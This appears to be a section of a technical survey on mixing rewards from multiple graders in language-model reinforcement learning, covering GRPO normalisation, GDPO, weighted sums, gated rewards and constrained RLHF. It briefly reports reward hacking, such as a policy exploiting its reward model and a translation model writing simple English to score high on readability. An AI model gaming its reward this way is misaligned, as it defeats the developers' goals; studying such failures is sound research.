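Most of the fall in the helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228 looks like a conflict between the two sets of preferences, because harmlessness training lowered that margin by a similar amount even when it came first. Bhandari and colleagues describe the fall as partial forgetting. The similar drops do not show that either stage reached its optimum, because the effects of two small updates to a network also tend to add up.

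Order mattered more in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, who trained on mathematics and chat in separate phases as well as together. A model trained on chat after mathematics scored 9.6 points below the chat specialist on chat, while one trained on mathematics after chat scored only 1.3 points below the mathematics specialist on mathematics. They attribute the difference to entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. Mathematics training usually lowered it, which left the policy fewer alternatives to explore in the chat phase. But chat performance also fell sharply when mathematics came second, so neither order preserved both skills.

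### Learning the grader from earlier rewards

A policy may be able to identify its grader without any cue in the prompt if it sees rewards as it works. A coding agent, for example, might submit a program, see its score and try again. Suppose the policy in the example writes two answers per episode, the same grader scores both, and the policy sees the first score before writing again. Always writing Q earns an average total of 11. The policy can raise this to 12 by writing Q first and using the score to identify the grader. If the score is 8, A is grading and the policy writes Q again, but if it is 3, B is grading and the policy switches to W.

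In a reward-mixing Markov decision process, each episode has several steps and is scored by one of several reward functions, which is chosen at random at the start and hidden from the learner. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) explains why knowing each action's average reward is not enough to find the best policy. Suppose two actions each earn a reward half the time. The hidden graders might both treat the actions alike, so that a reward for one predicts a reward for the other. Or each grader might reward only one of the actions, so that a reward for one rules out a reward for the other. The averages are the same in both cases, but the best responses to an early reward are opposite. A learner therefore has to estimate how often rewards for different actions occur together.

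Learning these correlations takes more data. For two equally likely reward functions, Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that needs a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable. In *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) extend the result to $M$ reward functions and episodes of $H$ steps. The exponent in their upper bound is the smaller of $2M-1$ and $H$, so going from two graders to three raises it from 3 to 5 if episodes have at least five steps. They do not assume that an episode is long enough to identify the grader with certainty, since a good policy can act on partial evidence.

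Most of the training described so far gives one score after the output is complete. $H$ is then 1, so there is no earlier reward to learn from, and the policy is again trained only towards the average. The theory applies to agents that receive feedback within a task, and only if the same grader stays long enough for an early score to be informative.

### Average and worst-case targets

Taking turns trains the policy towards a compromise in which a gain under one grader can offset a loss under another. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study the same objective, a weighted sum of several groups' rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that a group can usually get a policy it likes better by misreporting its preferences, for example by scoring its least favourite output even lower. Averaging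 gives more influence to graders with more extreme scores, even when no one exaggerates on purpose.

A developer who wants acceptable results under every grader could maximize the lowest expected score, $\min_k \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]$, but random turns train the policy towards the highest average score. On the raw scores without a KL penalty, maximizing the average means always choosing Q, which scores 8 from A and 3 from B. Maximizing the lowest expected score means choosing Q 29% of the time and W 71% of the time, for an expected score of 4.43 from both graders.

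That is a poor result if the developer wants correct answers, and it depends on the arbitrary scales the graders use. B's scores are low, so the worst-case target mainly favors the answers B prefers. Adding five points to every score from B leaves its ranking of the answers and the average target unchanged, but the worst-case policy then always writes Q.

Measuring each score against a fixed reference policy removes this dependence on arbitrary constants. In the example, comparing scores with those of the uniform starting policy gives 76% Q and 24% W. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) use such a comparison to train a reward model that gives the policy a low score relative to a reference policy while still predicting the human preferences in the data. The policy is whatever scores best under that reward model. On a summarization task, they sampled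 several summaries and kept the highest-scoring one. The share of these that beat human-written summaries rose from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model to 39.2% with the pessimistic one.

Xu and colleagues take the worst case over competing estimates of one set of preferences, where a low score from one plausible model is a reason to suspect that another model's score is too high. This reasoning doesn't apply to graders with different criteria. B gave P a score of 1 because P hedges, which is no evidence that A was wrong to judge P correct.

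## What happens when graders use different scales, and what does normalisation repair?

When graders with different scales score outputs in the same group, training can make a good output less likely just because a stricter grader scored it. In the running example, suppose Grader A scores P (hedged, correct) and W (confident, wrong), while Grader B scores Q (plain, correct). The scores are then 8 for P, 3 for Q and 3 for W. Their mean is 4.67 and their standard deviation is 2.36, so GRPO gives P an advantage of 1.41 and gives Q and W the same advantage, −0.71. The policy becomes less likely to write Q, even though Q is correct and A would have scored it 8.

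A 3 is an average score by B's standard, but GRPO treats it as a bad one because the group's mean comes mostly from A's scores. If each answer gets a grader at random, there are eight possible assignments, and Q's advantage is negative in two of them. Over all eight, the advantages average 0.35 for Q, −0.10 for P and −0.25 for W. In this example, mixed groups make training noisier but don't reverse its overall direction.

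Two graders' scales can differ in offset, when one grader scores everything higher, and in spread, when one grader's scores lie further apart. Normalisation shifts and rescales scores to make them comparable.

### One grader per group

If a single grader scores the whole group, GRPO's ordinary formula removes both differences. Replace every score $r_i$ with $ar_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The group mean becomes $a\bar{r} + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $ad$, so

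$$\frac{(ar_i + b) - (a\bar{r} + b)}{ad} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the offset $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch $a$, so marking out of 100 instead of 10 gives the same normalised rewards. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, checked this by shifting and stretching the rewards of stored outputs in three ways. The updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction as those from the original rewards, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9995 (1 means identical directions).

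Other common formulas remove less. The table assumes that the grader changes from group to group.

| Method | Advantage | Offset differences | Spread differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation (GRPO) | $(r_i - \bar{r})/d$ | Removed | Removed |
| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | $r_i - \bar{r}$ | Removed | Kept |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | $(r_i - \bar{r})/d_{\text{batch}}$ | Removed | Kept |
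| Batch normalisation | $(r_i - \bar{r}_{\text{batch}})/d_{\text{batch}}$ | Kept | Kept |

Batch normalisation takes the mean and standard deviation over all the outputs in a training step. If A scores half the groups and B the other half, and each group contains P, Q and W, the batch mean is 4.67. Q is 3.33 points above that mean when A scores it and 1.67 below when B does. This shift doesn't bias the average update, but it adds noise that subtracting each group's own mean would have removed.

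Under Dr. GRPO, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* uses, a grader that marks out of 100 would have ten times as much influence on the policy as one that marks out of 10. Dividing by a batch standard deviation doesn't correct this, because it scales both graders' scores by the same factor.

With a single pass/fail checker, the choice among these formulas often matters little. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, compared normalising over a group, normalising over a minibatch (part of a batch) and not normalising, and found no significant difference in performance. However, *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, got better results from the group mean with the batch standard deviation than from full group normalisation. Its experiments used 4- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics with correctness as the reward, so the result doesn't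 carry over to graders with different spreads.

The earlier calculation with groups of two showed a drawback of full group normalisation. Dividing by each group's standard deviation can change what the policy learns when the grader varies between groups. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a version of this problem when training models to forecast uncertain events. The event's outcome affects the scores of every forecast in the group, much as a randomly drawn grader would. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the possible outcomes different weights, which biases the expected advantage and makes the trained model overconfident.

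The distortion can be large even in bigger groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated the mix of answers that training settles on when the reward includes a diversity bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted that mix by up to 0.19 in probability. Trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the prediction.

### Separate statistics for each grader

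Mixed groups need statistics that belong to the grader and not to the group. A simple method keeps a running mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ of everything grader $k$ has scored, and updates them a little with each new score:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mu_k + \alpha r, \qquad r' = \frac{r - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

The small number $\alpha$ sets how quickly old scores lose weight, and the variance $s_k^2$ follows a similar rule. If the policy has been writing P, Q and W equally often, A's scores have a mean of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 2.36, and B's have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.63. The mixed group's scores of 8, 3 and 3 become 0.71 for P, 0 for Q and −1.41 for W. Their mean is −0.24, so Q now has a positive advantage. A shared running mean for both graders would not help, because it would shift all three scores equally.

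Normalisation assumes that both graders score similar work. If B scores only difficult prompts, its average is low partly because the policy fails on them, and normalisation hides those failures. The statistics also lag behind a policy that is improving quickly.

Changing statistics cause a further problem for PPO and other algorithms that train a second network to predict the baseline. The network learns in normalised units, so each time $\mu$ and $s$ change, its old predictions stand for different raw scores. PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016 for agents that play video games, corrects the network's last layer at the same moment. If the network predicts $s(w \cdot h + b) + \mu$ from its internal features $h$, PopArt sets

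$$w' = \frac{s}{s'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{s\,b + \mu - \mu'}{s'}$$

where primes mark the new values. The prediction in raw units then stays exactly the same. GRPO has no such network and doesn't need the correction.

Another option for mixed groups is to compare each output only with others that received the same kind of score. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to improve analogue circuits, does this because its simulator cannot measure every proposed design. It compares all the designs in a group on validity, but only the measured ones on performance. A design that has no others to be compared with gets a performance advantage of zero. In the mixed group above, P would get 1, W would get −1, and Q, as B's only answer, would get 0. Training would no longer discourage Q, but the model wouldn't learn from it either. This approach also assumes that each grader's set of answers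 is equally good on average. If A scored the two best answers, the second best would still get −1.

When the dataset determines the grader, normalising by dataset has nearly the same effect as normalising by grader. Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide which of six other language models to consult about a question. They first normalised each part of the reward within its group and added the parts. Next, they multiplied each group's advantages by the group's reward spread relative to the batch average, within set limits, which restores some of the information that group normalisation removes. Finally, they normalised each dataset's advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Leaving out the last two steps lowered average accuracy on seven question sets from 48.1% to 45.6%. They removed both steps together,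 so the experiment doesn't show how much the normalisation by dataset contributed.

### GDPO

When several graders score every output, developers usually add up the scores and run GRPO on the total, but this can hide large differences. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two outputs and two pass/fail rewards. In one group, the first output fails both checks and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first output again fails both but the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both groups, as it does for any two unequal scores.

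Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises before adding:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation.
2. Add the results, with weights if some rewards matter more.
3. Normalise the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

In symbols, with $k$ running over the rewards:

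$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k}{d_k}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

In the first group, one check contributes −1 and 1, and the other contributes nothing because both outputs fail it. In the second group both checks contribute, which gives −2 and 2 before the batch step. (Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2, since they calculate the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$.)

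They also argue that GDPO recovers a signal when three outputs each have a total reward of 1, for instance when two pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. This is wrong if the checks have equal weights, because each output that passes one check fails the other, so the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel. A signal appears only if the weights differ or there is a third reward.

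The experiments compared GDPO with GRPO on calling software tools and on mathematics. The tool-calling rewards were a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a pass/fail format check. The mathematics rewards were checks for the right answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word pieces).

| Model and test | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
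| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool calling | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
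| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs. AIME is the benchmark most favourable to GDPO. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. However, it kept more answers within the length limit in all 15. On programming tasks with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile.

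Liu and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. The smaller tool-calling model then reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% on format. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that format scores vary by at most one point, while correctness scores vary by up to six. Without the division, groups whose outputs differ only in format produce much smaller updates than groups whose outputs differ in correctness.

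Other teams have had mixed results. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on two rewards, one for following the description and one for how much people would like the picture. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse, while GDPO improved both. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of notes on training runs, reports four attempts to normalise rewards separately, some with up to five rewards. None beat a single reward in which the secondary goals counted only if the answer was correct. One attempt crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so not all four are fair tests, but the collection mainly attributes the results to normalisation diluting the correctness signal.

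### Normalisation sets the weights

Dilution is possible because dividing each grader's scores by their spread gives all the graders equal influence. In the running example, this changes which answers training prefers:

| Answer | A, standardised | B, standardised | Average | Average of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: hedged, correct | 0.71 | −1.22 | −0.26 | 4.5 |
| Q: plain, correct | 0.71 | 0 | 0.35 | 5.5 |
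| W: confident, wrong | −1.41 | 1.22 | −0.09 | 4.0 |

After standardisation, the wrong answer W ranks above the correct answer P. The raw average ranked P higher because it gave more weight to the grader whose scores varied more. A's scores have a standard deviation of 2.36 and B's have one of 1.63, so A had 59% of the influence. Standardisation cuts this to 50%, and P falls below W once A's share drops under about 54%. But the raw weights came from the scales the graders happened to use. If B had marked from 10 to 50, the raw average would also have put W first. Developers therefore have to choose the weights according to their goals, whether or not they normalise.

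GDPO's weights also shift during training as pass rates change. For a pass/fail check that a share $p$ of the group passes, the gap between passing and failing after normalisation is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap is 2 if half the group passes, and 4.1 if only one output in 16 passes or only one in 16 fails. A check that the policy almost always passes can therefore outweigh one that it passes about half the time.

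When graders disagree, their scores partly cancel. If two graders' standardised scores have correlation $\rho$, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}$. This is 2 for graders who agree perfectly but 0.52 for A and B, whose correlation is −0.87. GDPO therefore makes smaller updates for groups in which the graders conflict, whereas GRPO rescales the total and makes every group's update equally large. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts GDPO's batch step for such correlations, but it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so the relative sizes of the groups' updates stay the same.

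With GRPO on a total score, even weights that developers set deliberately can disappear. Suppose the reward is $r_{\text{task}} + c\,s$, where $s$ is a secondary score and $c$ is a small coefficient meant to keep it minor. If every output in a group fails the task, $r_{\text{task}}$ is constant, and the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{c\,s_i - c\,\bar{s}}{c\,d_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{d_s}$$

Normalisation cancels the coefficient on the secondary score, so that score produces a full-sized update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this in agents that earned extra reward for predicting what they would see next. Changing the coefficient over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the normalised signal, and training collapsed every time.

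### Sigmoids and ranks

The methods so far rescale scores along a straight line, so an extreme score remains extreme. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, instead pass the score through the S-shaped function $\sigma$. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares an output's reward-model score $r$ with the scores of $M$ reference outputs from the starting model:

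$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

Each term is the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the new output to the reference output. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a lead of 6 points gives 0.998, so the policy gains little by raising an already high score.

A 2-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO, and a judge compared its outputs with those of the starting model. After adjustment for length, the model trained with PAR won 70.8% of comparisons. Training on raw scores reduced the win rate to 0.1%, because the policy learned to exploit the reward model. Standardising with a running mean and standard deviation did no better, at 0.03%, while scaling by the running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%. Both of these methods rescale rewards linearly, but dividing by the full range makes rewards small relative to the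 KL penalty, which may be why the second worked. In the same setting, a stronger KL penalty also raised the win rate.

Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit under GRPO, and they note that PAR mainly keeps the policy from deteriorating after the best point in a training run and does little to improve that point. PAR is attractive for several graders because a probability of winning means the same thing for every reward model, but only if the models' score differences predict preferences accurately. A model whose scores are stretched tenfold would give values close to 0 or 1 almost every time, and a judge's marks out of 10 can't be interpreted as probabilities of winning.

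Ranks discard the scale completely. *GOPO* (2026) gives the output in place $\rho_i$, counting from the best, the advantage

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

The best output gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. *RankBuffer* (2026) spaces its rewards evenly from −1 to 1 and then applies GRPO's usual normalisation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* has a judge compare every pair of outputs in a group and uses each output's share of wins as its reward, so the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

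Ranks fix a problem that standardisation cannot. In the earlier example, one grader scored three outputs 0, 0.1 and 1, and another scored them 0, 0.9 and 1. The graders agreed on the order, but the middle output's advantage was negative under the first and positive under the second. With ranks, it is 0 under both. Ranks still don't determine how much weight each grader should get. If A and B each rank all three answers and a tie counts as half a win, the average win rates are 0.63 for Q, 0.50 for W and 0.38 for P, so the wrong answer again beats the hedged correct one.

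### When answers nearly tie

Ranking scores, like dividing them by the group's spread, gives tiny differences as much weight as large ones. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After standardisation, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the judge's scores vary by about 0.05 between runs, the second group's advantages may be only noise, yet they move the policy as much as the first group's.

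*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the variance of the noise in a group's normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples the variance of the noise. Pass/fail rewards limit this effect. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives this limit and shows that it does not hold when the reward is an average over many people.

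That paper trained models to recommend items and rewarded them according to how many of up to 40 people had named each item. If one output in a group matched a single person's choice and the others matched nobody's, dividing by the group's spread gave that output the same advantage as if all 40 people had named its item. In one run the policy's KL divergence from its starting model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled for the length of its lists, and the division even helped, so they describe the amplification as a worst case.

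The obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved training when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference for mathematics with exact pass/fail checks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* also reports faster improvement without the division. However, its version without division multiplied every advantage by 6, so any group with a standard deviation above about 0.17 got a larger update than under standard GRPO.

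Two compromises keep some control over scale. Dividing by the batch standard deviation preserves the difference between close and clear-cut groups, as *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirmed by applying both kinds of normalisation to the same estimates. Developers can also set a minimum for the divisor, which *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests for a different training algorithm with the same problem. With several graders, either approach works best after developers remove each grader's own scale. Otherwise, a group can look like a near tie only because its grader uses a narrow range.

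### Screening out updates that noise could reverse

Huang and colleagues tried to identify the groups in which a judge's randomness matters most. They used a 32-billion-parameter judge to score stored groups of eight outputs twice against a rubric. A change in one score altered all eight advantages, because scores are normalised using the group's mean and standard deviation. In some groups, an update based on one scoring would partly undo an update based on the other.

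Before training, SetGRPO uses these double scorings to measure how far rescoring typically moves a group's advantages. It then draws a region around the advantages from one scoring that should contain those from a second scoring 95% of the time. During training, the judge scores each new group only once. SetGRPO considers updates between a cautious minimum and the ordinary GRPO update, and picks the largest that points broadly the same way as the update from every set of advantages in the region. If none does, the group contributes nothing. The researchers set the acceptance threshold using separate double-scored groups, aiming for at most 8% of accepted updates to reverse under a second scoring.

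On ten benchmarks in medicine, writing and instruction following, SetGRPO raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 55.4 with GRPO to 60.3. The gains were similar for two other models. Each training step took about a quarter longer. SetGRPO kept roughly 70% of groups. Discarding the same number at random gave an average of 54.8, so the choice of groups mattered.

Fewer reversals alone seem unlikely to explain a gain of nearly five points. With ordinary GRPO updates, 3.5% of the accepted groups and 11.8% of the rejected ones would have reversed, or about 6% overall. SetGRPO's own updates reversed in 4.7% of accepted groups, only slightly less than that overall rate. The method also cannot detect a mistake that the judge makes every time. If B scored the example twice and put W first both times, the two updates would agree, and the group would look reliable.

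## How are rewards for different goals mixed, and which goal wins?

Normalisation puts scores on a common scale, but developers still have to decide how much correctness should count against length, safety or style. Most use a weighted sum:

$$s = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a length reward to the original reward with an explicit weight. Which goal improves most depends on the weights, how much each reward varies, how easy each is to raise and whether the rewards rise together, so the goal with the largest weight does not always improve most.

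### The Pareto frontier

A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. In the running example, always writing Q (plain, correct) and always writing W (confident, wrong) are both on the frontier. Always writing P (hedged, correct) is not, because Q gets the same score from Grader A and a higher one from Grader B.

The weights determine where on the frontier training ends. Without a KL penalty, the policy ends up always writing Q if A's share of the weight is above 2/7 (about 29%) and always writing W if it is below. Lowering A's share from 90% to 30% therefore has no effect on the final policy, but lowering it further to 28% switches the policy from Q to W. A KL penalty makes this transition gradual.

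A weighted sum can also miss compromises. Suppose one answer scores 10 for correctness and 0 for brevity, a second scores the reverse, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights sum to one, the better of the first two always gets at least 5, so the third, which gets 4, never wins. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes the general point that fixed weights cannot reach the parts of a Pareto frontier that curve inwards. This matters more if every answer has to be acceptable than if the developer cares only about averages, since a policy that writes each of the first two answers half the time averages 5 on both goals.

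### Effective weights

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward influences training when GRPO normalises the total. In a large group, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, $\sigma$ is that of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the others. Take two unrelated rewards with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

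The team saw the consequences when it trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured translation accuracy and the other measured readability. The readability reward varied more in the training run the team plotted. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing simple English, and earned 0.99 for readability. A judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, raised this to 68.8%. With two other starting models, GRPO also raised readability and lowered accuracy, but the judge still preferred its translations to the originals.

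Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a rule for which goals improve. After a small update of size $\eta$, the average of reward $m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

where the covariances are taken over the policy's own outputs for a prompt. A goal improves if outputs with a high total also tend to score well on that goal.

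In the running example, if the policy writes all three answers equally often, the variance is 5.56 for A's scores and 2.67 for B's, and their covariance is −3.33. With equal weights, training raises A's average and lowers B's. Both rise only if B has between 56% and 62.5% of the weight. This range closes as training proceeds, because once the policy has stopped writing P, any change that raises one grader's average lowers the other's.

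Lu and Jiang also studied whole training runs in which small models were rewarded for accurate, concise and clear mathematics answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 53.5% accuracy when accuracy was the only reward, but 35.9% when the reward was a weighted sum of all three. In a summarisation task, the model's output shrank from 44 tokens to about four, becoming more faithful to the source but covering much less of it.

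The damage depended on the model as well as the mixing method. On two Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly all of the nine established methods tested. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, it fell only under the plain weighted sum. The covariance rule did not predict every decline. In the summarisation run, coverage collapsed even though its covariance was negative on only about 2% of prompts. The rule describes one small step, so it can't predict the outcome of a long run.

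### Lower weights and gated rewards

Lowering the weight of an easy goal that is winning may have little effect unless the cut is large. In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with a weight of 1 for correctness and a weight of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently increase it. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

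Their explanation is that writing a short answer is much easier than solving the problem, so the policy maximises the length reward first unless its weight is very small. Another possible reason is that, when both rewards are pass/fail, lowering the length weight $w$ changes the gaps between total rewards but not their order. For any $w$ between 0 and 1, a correct short answer scores $1+w$, a correct long one 1, a wrong short one $w$ and a wrong long one 0. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and GRPO's normalisation cancels $w$, as shown earlier.

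A gated reward changes the order. The policy earns the easy reward only if it has met the harder goal:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wrong answers now score 0 whatever their length.

| Benchmark | Measure | GRPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
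| | Over the limit | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC | Accuracy | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| | Over the limit | 0.6% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| MATH | Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| | Over the limit | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

With GDPO, gating raised accuracy on three of five benchmarks, left it unchanged on MATH and lowered it slightly on the fifth. With GRPO, it raised accuracy only on AIME. More answers exceeded the length limit in every case, especially on AIME, where the problems are hardest and the policy most often gets no reward for being brief. Gating also made the weights work as intended, so reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

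When two goals conflict on the same output, a gate gives the harder goal priority by counting the easier goal's reward only if the harder one is met. In the running example (equal weights, KL weight of 1), if B's score counts only for correct answers, the optimal policy writes W 1.3% of the time instead of 14%. However, the easier goal provides no training signal on prompts where the policy always fails the harder one. Verifier mistakes also do more harm, because a correct answer that the verifier rejects loses both rewards.

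Multiplying rewards can have a similar effect. In their work on political bias, Phan and colleagues multiplied the reward for balanced framing by an auxiliary helpfulness reward, so an unhelpful answer received no reward, however balanced it was. Multiplication works as a gate only if the more important score can fall to zero. Multiplying A's and B's raw scores gives 8 for P, 24 for Q and 15 for W, so the wrong answer outscores a correct one.

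### Constraints with multipliers

Developers can also set a limit instead of a weight. Safe RLHF, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold $d$. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of outputs, and the two models give each output a reward $r$ and a cost $c$.
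2. The algorithm raises a multiplier $\lambda$ if the average cost is above $d$ and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average cost is below $d$. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard update.
3. The policy takes a training step on the adjusted reward $r - \lambda c$, for example with PPO, as in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

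The multiplier is a weight that training sets automatically. A high enough reward can still outweigh an individual output's cost, and the limit applies only to the average. Suppose a developer wants to maximise B's score while keeping A's average at 7 or more. The best policy meets this constraint exactly, but it writes Q 80% of the time and W, which is wrong, the other 20%.

The multiplier may also fail to settle. Here, Q and W earn the same adjusted reward when $\lambda$ is 0.4. Training favours W below that value and Q above it, so without a KL penalty the policy can swing between them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that guarantees for multiplier methods hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is not feasible. The paper instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when expected cost exceeds the limit. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.4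 for each point that A's average falls below 7 would remove the incentive to break the limit. It would still allow 20% of answers to be wrong, since this limit is also an average.

### Prompt-dependent routing and the mixture of judges

A single set of weights may not suit every prompt. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10%, which may work for ordinary requests but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. The paper's method, developed at Meta and called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), sorted prompts into five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, engagement, and harmful intent. The team chose a reward model, judges and training settings for each task. The first three tasks shared a reward model for helpfulness, while engagement and harmful intent each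 had their own. Judges for general chat looked for needless refusals and factual errors, and a safety judge checked answers to harmful requests.

The main version of CGPO worked as follows:

1. The policy wrote several outputs for each prompt.
2. The task's judges, which could be rule-based programs or language models, checked each output for violations.
3. An output that passed every check received $\sigma(r - r_{\text{base}})$, the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a baseline answer. An output that failed any check received 0.
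4. The algorithm computed an update for each task, then added the updates using fixed task weights.

When goals conflict on the same output, a failed check overrides any preference for style, much as in a gated reward. Routing also prevents some conflicts by leaving out goals that don't apply to the task, but a dangerous request misclassified as general chat would be judged by the wrong standard.

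The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with CGPO and with PPO, which used one reward model for all prompts and no judges. On MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, PPO's score fell to 0.2% with no worked examples in the prompt, while CGPO reached 63%. With four examples, both scored 62%. The PPO model could evidently still program, but may have stopped answering in the format the test required. Removing the judges from CGPO caused a similar collapse after about 180 steps, so the judges accounted for much of CGPO's advantage.

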